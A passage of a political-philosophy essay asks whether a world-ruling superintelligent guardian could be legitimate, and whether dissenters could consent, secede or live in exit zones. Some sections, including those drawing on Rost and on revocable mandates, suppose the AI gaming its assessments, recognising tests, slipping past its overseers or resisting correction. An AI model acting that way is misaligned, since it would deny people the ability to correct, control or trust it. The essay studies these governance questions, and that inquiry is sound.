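It is hard to say in advance how much a guardian's subjects would have to give up. Most people would never want to build a pathogen, so a ban would barely restrict them, but enforcing it might require them to give up a great deal. If people can one day engineer a pathogen with equipment that fits in a kitchen, the guardian may have to watch every kitchen permanently, whereas Carolyn lost her car only temporarily.

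Klosko suggests combining the duty of rescue with reciprocity, the duty to benefit those who have benefited us. The 200,000 have had the guardian's protection all their lives and might owe something for it, such as a contribution to its costs. But they probably don't owe the guardian permanent obedience in return for a service they could not decline.

In his essay in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?* (2005), Wellman argues that obeying the law is each person's fair share of a common effort to rescue others. A. John Simmons, his co-author and opponent, replies that this argument and every other attempt to establish a general duty to obey the law fail. Wellman himself did not think that people may never leave their state. According to Sharp, he compares a government that forbids emigration to a husband who forces his wife to stay married to him.

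### Judging a guardian by its results

Wellman's second premise is that nobody could have the benefits without the state. The founders could compare the guardian with treaties and ordinary governments when they created it. A hundred and fifty years later, nobody alive has seen an alternative tried, so the 200,000 need some other way to judge whether the guardian is still necessary.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a standard that might help, the service conception of authority. Under this standard, an authority is legitimate when people act more in line with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A parent already has a reason not to give a sick child too much medicine, and does better by following a pharmacist's instructions than by guessing. Similarly, the 200,000 already have a reason not to start a pandemic. A superintelligence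 may be much better than they are at telling which experiments could cause one, and they don't have to understand how it does this to benefit from its directives.

Raz's standard applies to particular directives and areas of life, so the guardian might have authority over pathogens, where it knows more than anyone, and none over how people worship or bring up their children.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who heads an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, considers Raz's account the most promising route to legitimacy for a superintelligent authority. But he doubts that people could apply it, because it relies on them judging an authority's record for themselves. They can do this with a central bank, because anyone can see whether prices are rising. It is much harder when an authority has changed the world so much that nobody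 can tell what would have happened without it. A superintelligence could also anticipate the measures people use to assess it, and shape the results.

Protection from catastrophe is particularly hard to assess. People would see the same century and a half without an engineered pandemic whether the guardian had stopped a hundred plots or there had been none. Human inspectors could secretly order dangerous DNA and count how often the guardian intervened. This would give them some evidence of its competence, unless it recognised the tests. They would learn much less about whether the guardian was also using its power for anything else.

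### Can the governed control it?

Even an excellent record would not satisfy the political philosopher Philip Pettit. He thinks people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably for decades, but the master could change his mind tomorrow and nothing would stop him. Pettit calls this domination. He thinks a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them only if the citizens have "equally shared control" over those in power.

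Under Pettit's standard, a government need not dominate people who can't leave, provided they jointly control it. This is why position two requires a voice as well as good protection. That voice must be able to stop the guardian, because a guardian that merely listens and then decides for itself still dominates its subjects, even if it treats them well.

Rost examines whether people could have this kind of control over a superintelligence, using six dimensions drawn from political theory and research on AI safety. In his test case, which is milder than most guardians, a single AI has authority over one defined task, such as monitoring existential risks, while human governments keep all other powers. They can override the AI or dissolve its role, and they must renew its mandate periodically. Rost excludes world government from the case and assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.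 He still finds structural failures on four of the six dimensions, meaning ones that come from the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers and would recur however people built the system.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A sound basis for authority, including reasons that citizens can assess | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest and direct the authority | Structural failure that needs new theory |
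| Subsidiarity | The authority acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Other institutions can carry on if the authority breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | The authority must explain its decisions and face sanctions | Failure that technical progress might resolve |
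| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct the authority or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might resolve, though this is open to dispute |

The subsidiarity problem is that an authority which does one job well tends to acquire others. Legislatures may hand over more powers because they are impressed, and in a crisis people may welcome help that goes beyond the authority's mandate. They could agree to every step and still end up governing very little themselves. Rost thinks independent courts might hold the authority to its limits, but existing safeguards are only mildly encouraging. In 2012 twelve national parliaments in the European Union used a formal warning procedure against a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so for lack of political support and did not accept the parliaments' objection.

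Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another, so that one failure doesn't bring down everything. A guardian could adopt this design if the systems together formed a single agency, as the branches of a government do. If they were truly independent powers, there would no longer be a singleton.

The two failures he thinks need new theory are more serious for position two. On legitimacy, he separates reasoning that people have not yet been shown from reasoning they could never follow. Courts in Wisconsin, for example, have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely offenders are to reoffend. Its developer kept the workings secret, but humans could have understood them. A superintelligence might disclose everything, and people might still be unable to follow its reasons or tell whether to accept them. On non-domination, the usual remedies are to strengthen oversight or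 replace officials, but neither removes the problem if the AI is capable enough to get round its overseers.

Rost adds that the safeguards would tend to fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else, because they can judge the bank's performance. Overseers who can't judge an AI's performance lose the benefit of its explanations and have no good basis for correcting it.

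Rost's argument is conceptual. No superintelligent authority exists to test, so his findings depend on his assumptions about what one would be like and on the standards he chose. To the objection that standards from democratic theory are bound to condemn a non-human ruler, he replies that they give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely pass on accountability. This shows that not everything fails under his framework, but because humans run all of those institutions, it can't show that a superintelligence could have passed. His test is also strict, since he treats failure on any one of six dimensions as enough to reject a proposal, while admitting that no existing institution of the kind he studies meets all six perfectly.

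His finding on legitimacy seems too pessimistic about the core prohibitions. Ordinary people can understand why engineering a pandemic should be illegal. Problems would arise when the guardian applied the ban, for example if it closed a vaccine laboratory in the territory of the 200,000 because of a forecast that no human could check. A court could require the guardian to give a reason that humans can understand for each closure. The guardian would then be unable to act on some dangers that only it could detect, but people might accept that loss so that they can assess how they are ruled.

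A narrow mandate does less to solve the problem of domination. Even if the guardian limits itself to pathogens, weapons and superintelligence, it may be able to take over everything else whenever it chooses. People would then keep the rest of their freedom only because the guardian leaves them alone.

### Could people born later end it?

Defenders of position two can reply by proposing that later generations have regular power over the guardian itself, for instance through a worldwide renewal vote every 25 years. Someone who lived to 80 would then vote on the guardian two or three times as an adult, so no generation would be bound by the founders' choice alone. Much would depend on what happened when neither side won a majority. Each generation would have to choose the guardian again if it lapsed without majority support, but the founders' decision would keep a permanent advantage if the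 guardian continued until a majority abolished it.

In principle, then, a majority born long after the founding could vote the guardian out, but they might be too frightened to do so. If no other institution could prevent a pandemic, voters would have to choose between the guardian and serious danger, and they might renew its rule for centuries without wanting it. A fairer vote would need a credible replacement on the ballot, such as a human-run inspectorate that had kept its own staff and laboratories. Renewal votes also can't remove the failures that Rost describes, since his test case already included such votes.

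A revocable mandate would let a human assembly or court suspend or dissolve the guardian without waiting for the next vote. For similar reasons, Rome set a six-month limit on the dictators its Senate could appoint in an emergency. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks the limit worked because a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't.

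A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from its overseers, so its builders would have to make it willing to shut down or constrain it so well that it couldn't resist. Nobody has shown how to do either at that level of ability. Rost allows that it might accept correction for its own reasons, perhaps because it valued human trust. People born later could revoke the mandate only if the builders' method still worked after many generations of upgrades and some of them still knew how to use it. The founders might also hesitate to give them this power, because a reckless or tyrannical faction could use it to switch off everyone's protection. Any safeguard strong enough to stop that faction might also stop a generation with good reasons to end the guardian.

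The third proposal is to make the first arrangement temporary. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, considers what should happen if the first project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work, becomes a de facto world government. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over how its AI behaved. If that AI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could gain enough advantage to disarm every other power and stop anyone from building a rival. Forethought says it holds its recommendations weakly. It argues only that this possibility makes certain features more desirable, not that they are best overall.

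One of those features is an explicitly interim arrangement, which the members would bind themselves to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard and that people will do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI, which is a sensible reason not to let the first generation settle everything.

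Later generations might not be able to use the deadline. Forethought would give votes to a coalition of democratic countries and fix each country's share, because otherwise a country could seize power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It acknowledges that the fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate to the countries' populations. If the 200,000 descend from people outside the coalition, they might have no vote at all. Forethought cites the fact that future people go unrepresented as a reason to think that including every country would gain relatively little, but that lack of representation is what the 200,000 were complaining about in the first place.

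A single renegotiation would also come too early to help later generations. If the members replaced the interim arrangement with a permanent one after 20 years, anyone born in the following century would be as bound as if the founders had made the first one permanent. Every replacement would need an end date as well, and someone would have to make the guardian respect it. By Forethought's own argument, the first project to build AGI could reach a point where it alone decided whether to give power back. A treaty could not force the project to renegotiate, so the limit would have to be built into the AI, which raises the same problem as a revocable mandate.

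If engineers solved that problem, a world majority could end the guardian in any generation, and position two would be much stronger than a promise of good treatment. The 200,000 would still be outvoted whenever most of the world wanted to keep the guardian. Rawls would see nothing wrong with losing a fair vote among equals. But the 200,000 want the guardian to stop governing them, and they may not want to take it away from the billions who want it. A vote on whether to keep it for the whole world does not let them leave on their own.

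## Position three: a dissenting group may secede

The 200,000 can neither emigrate nor outvote the rest of the world, but they could ask to take their land out of the guardian's rule and govern it themselves. Secession seems the natural answer when a guardian rules the whole world, because it does not require having somewhere else to go. However, a defender of secession has to explain why the group's wish to leave should override the claim of the guardian that already governs the land.

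Philosophers who think a group can have a right to secede disagree mainly about whether it must first have suffered an injustice. Choice theorists say that a majority living together in one region may leave simply because it wants to. Remedial theorists allow secession only as a last resort against serious wrongs. Under a smaller set of nationalist theories, only nations have the right. After 150 years, the 200,000 might or might not count as a nation.

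### Leaving without a grievance

Harry Beran, who defended "consent or leave", also defended secession on the basis of consent. As Graíño Ferrer and Kühn explain in *Democracy, Free Association and Boundary Delimitation*, he thought adults have a right to choose their political partners, much as they choose whom to marry. Neighbours can't easily live under different governments, so he gave the right to communities that share a territory. A region votes on whether to leave its state, and any smaller community inside the region may then hold its own vote, which overrides the larger one. Beran argued that repeating the vote puts as many people as possible under a government they want.

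Suppose 130,000 of the 200,000 want to leave the guardian and 70,000 want to stay. If 30,000 of those who want to stay live in one town, the town can vote to remain. The other 40,000 live scattered across the territory and have to accept the majority's decision.

Graíño Ferrer and Kühn object that nobody can hold the first vote until someone has decided who takes part. The 200,000 lose if the whole world votes and win if only their territory does. Beran answered, correctly, that repeated votes always produce a definite result. But somebody must still draw the first boundary, and the only body with the authority to draw it may be the guardian that the 200,000 want to leave.

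Beran did not think that every majority may secede. McGee (2000), in *La secesión reconsiderada*, lists six cases in which Beran would forbid it. A group may not secede if it:

- is too small to take on the basic responsibilities of an independent state;
- refuses to let groups within it secede in turn, where they could;
- wants to exploit or oppress a group within it that can't secede, for instance because its members live far apart;
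- occupies an area that the existing state completely surrounds;
- occupies an area that is culturally, economically or militarily essential to the existing state;
- occupies an area with a disproportionate share of the existing state's economic resources.

The condition on enclaves would rule out almost any secession from a guardian. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* reports that Allen Buchanan, the best-known remedial theorist, distinguishes secession at the edge of a state from "hole-of-the-donut" secession. In a world with one government, every new state on Earth would be surrounded by the state it left, and only a settlement at the outer limit of inhabited space could secede from the edge.

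McGee, a libertarian who thinks secession is always justified in theory, rejects the condition. He argues that an island state is also an enclave of sorts, surrounded by water, and that Vatican City manages well enough inside Rome. He thinks what matters is whether people and goods can move freely in and out. Beran himself later accepted that his theory could leave independent microstates inside larger ones. McGee's point holds as long as the surrounding state keeps its roads open. A guardian would control all the roads, ports and airspace around the 200,000, and if it closed them, the group would have no other neighbour to turn to.

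A guardian could also call every valley on Earth militarily essential, since a single unwatched laboratory might start a pandemic. McGee asks whether Germany or the Soviet Union should have controlled Poland because they needed a buffer zone, and why foreigners' interests should come before those of the people who live there. His objection is strong when the land matters because of its position and its inhabitants threaten nobody, but weaker when the danger would come from the territory itself. Even then, the guardian needs access for its inspectors, which is much less than the power to govern the valley.

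Christopher Heath Wellman's theory is about as permissive as Beran's but doesn't rely on consent. In *A Theory of Secession* (2005), he limits a state's borders in much the way that his rescue argument limited its laws. A state may govern a territory because it must in order to perform its functions, such as protecting rights and keeping order. If most people in a region want to leave, could perform those functions themselves, and would not stop the rest of the state from performing them, the state no longer needs to govern the region. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession*, he compares the state to parents whose authority ends when their child grows up, even if they raised the child well.

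Critics worry that rich regions would use this right to abandon poor ones. Wellman replies that a wealthy spouse may divorce and still owe support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that courts enforce a divorce settlement, but nobody could make a newly independent country keep paying. A guardian could make it pay, so this objection to Wellman is weaker in a world with a guardian.

### Could any group pass the capacity test?

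Wellman requires both the seceding group and the remaining state to be able to perform a state's basic functions. *Secession and Political Capacity* (Angell and Huseby, 2023) examines the version of this test that he developed with Andrew Altman. Under that version, a seceding group must be able to protect its members' human rights and respect the rights of everyone else, and the remaining state must still be able to do the same. The 200,000 could probably run courts, police and hospitals, since Tonga and the Seychelles do so with fewer people.

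Altman and Wellman thought the test would prevent tiny states from proliferating inside larger ones. Angell and Huseby disagree. They argue that other people's wrongdoing can't cancel a group's right to secede, so a tiny state shouldn't fail for the obvious reason that it couldn't defend itself. Otherwise a state could keep a region forever by threatening to poison its own citizens' drinking water if the region left, because what was left of the state would then be unable to protect its people. If the test doesn't require military defence, they think small indigenous groups could pass it, and in many circumstances even a single landowner could.

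The test looks very different if preventing a global catastrophe is one of a state's basic functions, as it seems to be. A government that can't stop its residents from murdering foreigners one at a time has failed at a basic function, and a resident who releases an engineered pathogen might murder millions.

Angell and Huseby's argument helps the group of 200,000 with dangers that come from outside its territory. If someone in another country releases a pathogen, that is someone else's wrongdoing, so the group's inability to defend itself doesn't count against it. But the group remains responsible for its own residents. It would have to notice a dangerous experiment in any kitchen or basement in its territory, which might require AI systems almost as capable as the guardian. The founders created the guardian because they believed independent governments couldn't detect such dangers reliably.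 If they were right, a larger population wouldn't help much, and a seceding continent of two billion people would also fail.

Every government today also fails this standard, which might suggest that it is too strict. A defender of the guardian can reply that people can't reasonably demand better protection than anyone is able to provide, but once the guardian exists, they can demand the protection it can provide. This reply is fair, but it has the awkward consequence that the more capable the guardian becomes, the harder it is for anyone to qualify to leave it.

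The guardian may also be the reason the group fails. One of the core prohibitions bans building a superintelligence without a licence, so the guardian may be denying the 200,000 the tools they need to police themselves. Altman and Wellman deny that a colonial power can defeat a colony's claim by withholding the resources it needs to show it can govern itself. Whether the comparison holds depends on the guardian's reasons. If a second superintelligence would be dangerous in anyone's hands, refusing the licence does not wrong the group. If the guardian also withholds safe monitoring equipment because it wants to remain indispensable, it is behaving like the colonial power.

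The remainder has to pass the test as well. The guardian could probably tolerate one gap in its coverage by checking everyone and everything that leaves the territory. But the test covers only one secession at a time. A thousand communities of 200,000 would contain only 2.5 per cent of the world's people, and each might pass by itself, yet the guardian might be unable to watch a thousand borders. When critics warn of a domino effect like this, Wellman replies that few groups could set up a working state. Angell and Huseby's argument weakens that reply unless the test includes preventing catastrophe. If it does, perhaps no group can leave.

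Wellman's reasoning, like his rescue argument, can be applied to each of the guardian's functions separately. The guardian might then keep its claim over catastrophic technology and lose the rest. That would give the 200,000 exit without sovereignty, which is much less than Wellman offers a region like Catalonia.

### Leaving as a remedy

Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, asks what liberal reason anyone could have for leaving a state that already gives them all the freedoms they would have in a new one. He also doubts that consent can play the role Beran gives it, since a parent can't cancel their duties to a child by withdrawing consent, and some duties to other citizens may be similar. Withdrawing consent surely can't cancel the duty not to endanger everyone else with a pathogen.

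Buchanan argues that a group needs a grievance to secede, because a reasonably just state has a rightful claim to its territory and can lose part of it only by seriously wronging the people who live there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his three main grounds: genocide or other large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and persistent violation of agreements that gave a group self-government within the state. In 2021 he was considering a fourth, the state's refusal even to negotiate self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it.

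On Buchanan's theory, the 200,000 have no right to secede from a guardian that has governed well, however much they dislike it. They have a stronger case if they descend from the people of one of the two countries that refused to sign the treaty. They could then compare themselves to the Baltic republics, which left the Soviet Union in 1991 and took back what it had unjustly seized. But they would have to show that the guardian's takeover was unjust and did not prevent an imminent disaster. Buchanan also asks how long such a claim lasts, and theirs would be about three times as old as the Baltic one.

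Broken promises might matter more in practice. Serbia's leader Slobodan Milošević ended Kosovo's autonomy in 1989, a standard example of Buchanan's third ground. If a guardian granted the 200,000 self-government and later took it away, they would have a stronger case for leaving than they had before the grant.

Other remedial theorists accept more wrongs as grounds for secession. According to McGee, Anthony Birch includes a democratic system's failure to safeguard a region's legitimate political and economic interests. Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, argues that nations have a general right to self-determination, which they can usually exercise inside a larger state by developing their own economy and culture. If the 200,000 are a nation and the guardian denies them that kind of self-determination, the denial could be the injustice that entitles them to leave.

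The 200,000 might also appeal to their small size. Voters who lose an election can normally hope to win the next one, but a group this small that disagrees with nearly everyone else about the purpose of government will probably never win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats being a permanent minority as a plausible ground for secession, though one that nobody has yet worked out in detail. The political philosopher Anna Stilz thinks the persistent alienation of such minorities calls for some change in institutions, though usually self-government within the state rather than a separate state.

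One attraction of Buchanan's theory is that it gives states a reason to be just, since just states keep their territory and unjust ones risk losing some of it. He worries that choice theories discourage good government, because a government that fears a vote to secede has a reason to centralise power and keep regions weak. Both incentives work only on a government that could lose territory against its will. A guardian that nobody can resist could mistreat the 200,000 and keep their land, so Buchanan's rule would influence it only if its builders had made it respect that rule.

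### How much risk a right can bear

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises both choice and remedial theories of secession for paying too little attention to how dangerous a secession would be. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove that Sweden had oppressed them. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia set off an ethnic war with mass killing. Choice theories seem right about cases like Norway, where little is at stake for outsiders, and remedial theories seem right about cases like Croatia.

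The danger of letting the 200,000 secede depends on what they request. If they accept the core prohibitions and want to run everything else, their case resembles Norway's. If they also want to be free of the prohibitions, it is far more dangerous than Croatia's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even extreme injustice may not give a group the right to secede when secession would probably cause a nuclear holocaust. By the same reasoning, a guardian could persecute the 200,000 and still be entitled to refuse the second request. They would have a powerful claim to make the persecution stop, or to have people replace the guardian, but no claim to take their territory beyond the reach of its inspectors.

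Altman and Wellman would describe the same case differently. As Angell and Huseby report, they think that a right to secede still exists when exercising it would endanger world peace, but that it ought to give way. The group can't leave on either view, but the difference affects what the guardian owes it afterwards. If the right still exists, the guardian should offer the closest safe substitute and reconsider the request when the danger falls, whereas it would owe nothing further if the danger cancelled the right.

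In *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, Weltman (2018) argues that a group has a right to secede if, and only if, its secession would make the world better from a cosmopolitan point of view, which holds that every person matters equally, whatever country they belong to. He thinks a group's right to govern itself is too weak to settle the matter alone, and he accepts that his theory has uncomfortable implications for colonialism and annexation. Under this theory, a conquered people would have no right to secede if doing so would make the world worse.

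His theory seems at first to give the 200,000 no hope of justifying their secession. Suppose seceding would add a one-in-a-million chance each year of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. The expected loss would be 8,000 lives a year, and only an enormous improvement in the lives of the 200,000 could make up for it.

But the same calculation has to include what everyone else might gain. Ilya Somin feared that if a world government became tyrannical, it would have no rivals and its victims would have no refuge. If the guardian had one chance in a thousand each year of becoming a tyranny, an independent society beyond its control could be very valuable to the other eight billion people. That society would have to survive the tyranny, though, and a community of 200,000 surrounded by a superintelligence almost certainly would not. Another problem is that the guardian would be best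 at estimating both risks, but one of them is the risk of its own corruption.

### With no other state in the world

When a region secedes today, other countries help determine whether it succeeds. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Secession* (2019) describes a process that ends when the region becomes a fully sovereign state, with effective control of its territory and recognition from other states. Under a guardian, there are no other states to recognise the region. The guardian could recognise it, but that would only be permission unless the guardian gave up its supremacy.

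Under Weltman's definition, much of the right to secede depends on there being other states. A group with the right can place others under a duty not to obstruct the creation of its state, to treat that state as they are obliged to treat any other, and not to annex it. In his example, the Montagues leave a state they share with the Capulets, and the neighbouring states of the Hatfields and the McCoys owe them these duties too. The 200,000 would be seceding from the guardian, and they have no neighbouring states. If the guardian ignores its duties, no other government is left to honour them, and the duty to treat the new state like any other means little when there are no other states.

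The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes two rights to secede. A group has the first if it does no wrong by seceding, and the second if others have a duty not to stop it. Today the first can be useful without the second, since a weak state may fail to stop the secession and foreigners may help it. The first alone would be useless against a guardian. Even if the 200,000 were justified in declaring independence, a guardian with no duty to let them go could quickly reverse the declaration.

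Someone also has to judge whether the conditions for secession are met. Buchanan's theory requires a finding that the state has committed a serious injustice and that only secession will remedy it. If the guardian makes that finding, it judges its own case. A human court could make it instead, but its rulings could bind the guardian only if people had the kind of control over a superintelligence that Tony Rost doubts they could have.

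Without an outside judge, the founders could write the rules for secession into the guardian's constitution. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opposes such clauses. Drawing on Hirschman, he argues that a minority that can leave may stop trying to persuade others, or may use the threat of leaving to veto whatever it dislikes. Buchanan replies that a constitution can make secession difficult without making it impossible. Ethiopia's, for example, requires two supermajorities and a waiting period. Buchanan adds that people may refuse to join a new union unless they can leave it, and the founders of a guardian might well face the same refusal when drafting its treaty.

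A new state's own minorities would also lack the protection that other countries can provide. Foreign governments can refuse to recognize a new state unless it treats its minorities decently, and new states have good reason to comply because recognition brings trade and loans. Persecuted people can flee across a border. After a secession from the guardian, only the guardian could apply that pressure or take in those refugees. The 200,000 would depend on it for nearly everything a country gets from abroad.

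### What a world authority does about secession

In *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?* (2015), Aleksandar Pavković starts from a worry raised by the political theorist Luis Cabrera. A world authority set up quickly to prevent nuclear war might provoke constant attempts to secede and become more centralised and repressive to stop them. People who had been fairly safe could end up in danger, so the cure "may well be worse than the disease". Pavković reviews four ways advocates of world institutions might deal with this problem. None of these advocates was writing about an AI guardian, and several of the weaknesses he finds depend on secessionists being able to fight back.

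In James Yunker's proposed Federal Union of Democratic Nations, member countries could leave peacefully whenever they liked and would keep their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons. Pavković points out that the Union might still be drawn into a civil war between supporters and opponents of leaving, and might end up fighting the secessionists to save lives. The larger problem is that Yunker avoids a violent response to secession by giving up on rapid protection. Humanity stays exposed to nuclear war while countries keep their weapons and trust slowly grows. A guardian that followed Yunker would have to let the 200,000 leave and build whatever they wanted. It could probably end a civil war among them with few deaths, but it would no longer be doing the job its founders gave it.

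Amitai Etzioni proposes a Global Safety Authority that would take nuclear weapons away from states, by force if necessary, because he thinks people's right to live "trumps" respect for national sovereignty. He exempts Russia and the United States for practical reasons. He doesn't discuss secession from the Authority, but Pavković infers that it could use lethal force against a weak state that tried to leave. The weakness in Etzioni's proposal is that the state might retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if he is right about which value matters more.

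Etzioni's position becomes much easier to defend if the guardian is too strong to resist, because it need not fear retaliation. It would have no reason to exempt great powers, and it might be able to dismantle a laboratory without killing anyone. If it did have to kill, it would face another of Pavković's objections, that it is very hard to justify deaths that are certain by pointing to a disaster that may never happen. Like Wellman's rescue argument, Etzioni's ranking of the right to live above sovereignty supports little beyond the core prohibitions, because it applies only where lives are at stake.

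Jonathan Schell proposed that all states agree to abolish their nuclear weapons but, to deter secession, keep defences against them and the ability to rebuild them at short notice. If one country broke the agreement, the others would rearm and cancel its advantage. Pavković thinks this might not deter a country that was about to lose a conventional war, since leaders who expect occupation may decide they have little left to lose.

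A guardian that prevented wars between countries would remove that motive. It would not need a balance of power either, because it could stop most secessions outright. Deterrence would matter only if some group had hidden a weapon, and it would then work badly for the reason Pavković gives. People who believed that the guardian was about to end their way of life might use a pathogen in desperation. Their neighbours also could not cancel the advantage by making their own pathogens.

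In Alexander Wendt's world state, everyone would share a common identity, the state would recognise all national identities, and secession would be a crime. Wendt regards secession as an attempt to recover the right to make war, and the world's police would suppress it like any other crime. Pavković replies that people with a common identity can still disagree deeply, for instance about whether to keep patients alive on machines. If such a dispute led a group to stop paying taxes, the state might use force, the group might defend itself, and an armed secession could begin among people who had never wanted their own country.

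The armed secession would fail at once against a guardian, or never start. Wendt would then have solved the problem of order, but he would not have shown that the 200,000 deserve punishment. A law that makes secession a crime treats a persecuted community the same as an ambitious warlord. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a group's lack of a right to secede doesn't imply that a state may use force to stop it.

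A guardian's strength mostly removes one part of Cabrera's worry, constant fighting, since few people start a rebellion that they are certain to lose. But it makes the other part, repression, more worrying. An ordinary government that refuses to let a region secede may lose soldiers and trade and face foreign condemnation, which gives it a reason to negotiate. A guardian could refuse the 200,000 and lose almost nothing, and it could go on refusing their descendants for as long as it lasted.

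## Position four: the guardian should permit exit zones

A guardian that could refuse the 200,000 for ever could also grant them most of what they want while giving up little itself. Under position four, the guardian should let them keep their land and run their own courts, schools and taxes, intervening only to enforce the core prohibitions.

The limits of Wellman's rescue argument for the guardian support permitting exit zones. If the argument justifies coercing unwilling people only as far as the core prohibitions require, the guardian's rule over them should probably extend no further.

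Another argument is that people are too different for one society to suit them all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asks readers to picture Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha, Frank Sinatra, Emma Goldman and their own parents living together in any utopia they have ever seen described. He asks whether it would be urban or rural, and whether it would have one religion, many or none. Nozick can accept that there is a best life for each person, as long as these lives differ too much for one kind of community to be best for everyone. So even a superintelligence that knew what was good for each of its subjects would have a reason to permit many kinds of community.

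Some ways of life need rules that bind the neighbours too, so they may be out of reach even under a tolerant guardian whose laws let people live as they please. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls trying to diet while his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge. He ate them, though he was free not to. Similarly, someone who wants to live in a town where people ask one another for advice instead of the guardian can't create that town just by not consulting the guardian herself.

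Zones would also let everyone else compare the guardian with an alternative, which they have not been able to do for 150 years. If people in a zone ran their own hospitals and died younger, or ran their own courts and trusted them more, people elsewhere would learn something about the guardian's services. The comparison would not show whether the core prohibitions are necessary, because they would apply in the zone too.

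Finally, if people could move to an exit zone, staying outside it would be some evidence that they accept the part of the guardian's rule they could have escaped by moving.

### Designs for living apart

The mildest precedent lets dissenters stay where they live. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a common principle of international law gave resident foreigners fewer privileges and duties than citizens. They had to obey the law and help defend the country against a serious invasion, but did not have to serve in its other wars. As Klosko recounts, Michael Walzer proposed offering native-born people the same status. At 19 or 20 they would either become full citizens and accept conscription, or become "resident aliens at home", who would permanently lose their political rights and fight only in an emergency.

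A dissenter in the middle of a large city could choose this option without moving. Under a guardian, though, it would be a bad trade, because she would still have to obey every law but would have given up her vote on what the laws should be.

Harry Beran's alternative was a "dissenters' territory" where people who refused to consent could go. Klosko complains that Beran says very little about what it would be like or why anyone would choose it. He thinks it keeps every disadvantage of having to consent or leave the country, and adds the stigma of living in a place reserved for dissenters. The complaint is fair if a guardian sends its critics to a remote island. It applies much less to the 200,000, who want to turn the place where they already live into a zone and would keep their homes and neighbours.

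Nozick proposed a society of such communities, which he called a framework for utopia. People could found communities, join any that would admit them, shape them as they liked and leave when they wished. The enforcer at the top would have a very small role, which Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes as stopping communities from attacking one another and protecting each person's right to leave. Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) points out that a failed experiment need not trap those who tried it, because they can leave.

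Nozick admitted that the real world would fall short of this ideal. There may not be enough people who want the same kind of community. Communities interfere with one another, moving is expensive, and some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. A guardian could ease most of these problems by settling disputes, paying fares and making sure that everyone knows what other communities exist. But it couldn't supply like-minded people to those who have too few to form a community.

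He also noticed that private ownership of every road could trap people on their own land. A rich enemy might buy all the plots around someone's house, and even a person who had bought a right of way would have to ask "exit to where?" A zone inside a guardian's world has the same problem on a larger scale, so its charter would have to guarantee passage across the land around it.

Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, compares a liberal society to a sea and its associations to islands. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that each association sets its own rules and enforces them on its members, and that people who won't comply leave or are excluded. Freedom of association therefore has value even for people who have no interest in freedom. A devout community can live by its beliefs whether its members chose or inherited them.

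Unlike Nozick, Kukathas places no superior authority above the communities. *The Liberal Archipelago* describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. A guardian could never fully adopt this design, because it would itself be a superior authority, but it could let other jurisdictions overlap. Someone might take a divorce to a religious court and a business dispute to a panel of merchants, and deal with the guardian only about pathogens. Dissenters scattered among other people could then leave much of the guardian's rule without having to gather in one place.

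In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat object that a right to leave a community without being coerced is not enough, because people also need the means to go. The same applies to joining a zone, since permission is of little use to someone who can't pay for the journey or speak the language.

Alexander's essay describes the central authority in the most detail. A wizard discovers an unknown archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, strict free-marketeers found another, and people who want to lose weight found a third with no donuts in the lounge. The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, which prevents wars between communities, stops pollution that harms other islands, and lets each community decide how much outside media to admit. UniGov also gives a free ticket to anyone who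 wants to leave their community, regulates how communities bring up children, and collects taxes.

In the newsletter post *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, unifixion interprets UniGov as having a very narrow mandate, which is to make every society respect the right of exit. Alexander's own list of its duties is longer, and most of the items address problems that communities would cause for one another or for their own members. A guardian that permitted zones would probably face the same problems. It would need to stop zones from invading each other and guarantee that residents could leave, so the rules it imposed on everyone would go somewhat beyond the three core prohibitions.

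Alexander doubts that the archipelago is practical, for two reasons. First, his imaginary settlers have a frontier of empty land, which the real world lacks, so a guardian would have to carve most new zones out of land that other people already use. Second, few people move for political reasons even when moving is easy. Americans can move to another state with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but hardly any do so for that reason, because they have friends, families, jobs and property where they are. An empty zone would therefore not prove that people were happy with the guardian.

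### How much a community can leave

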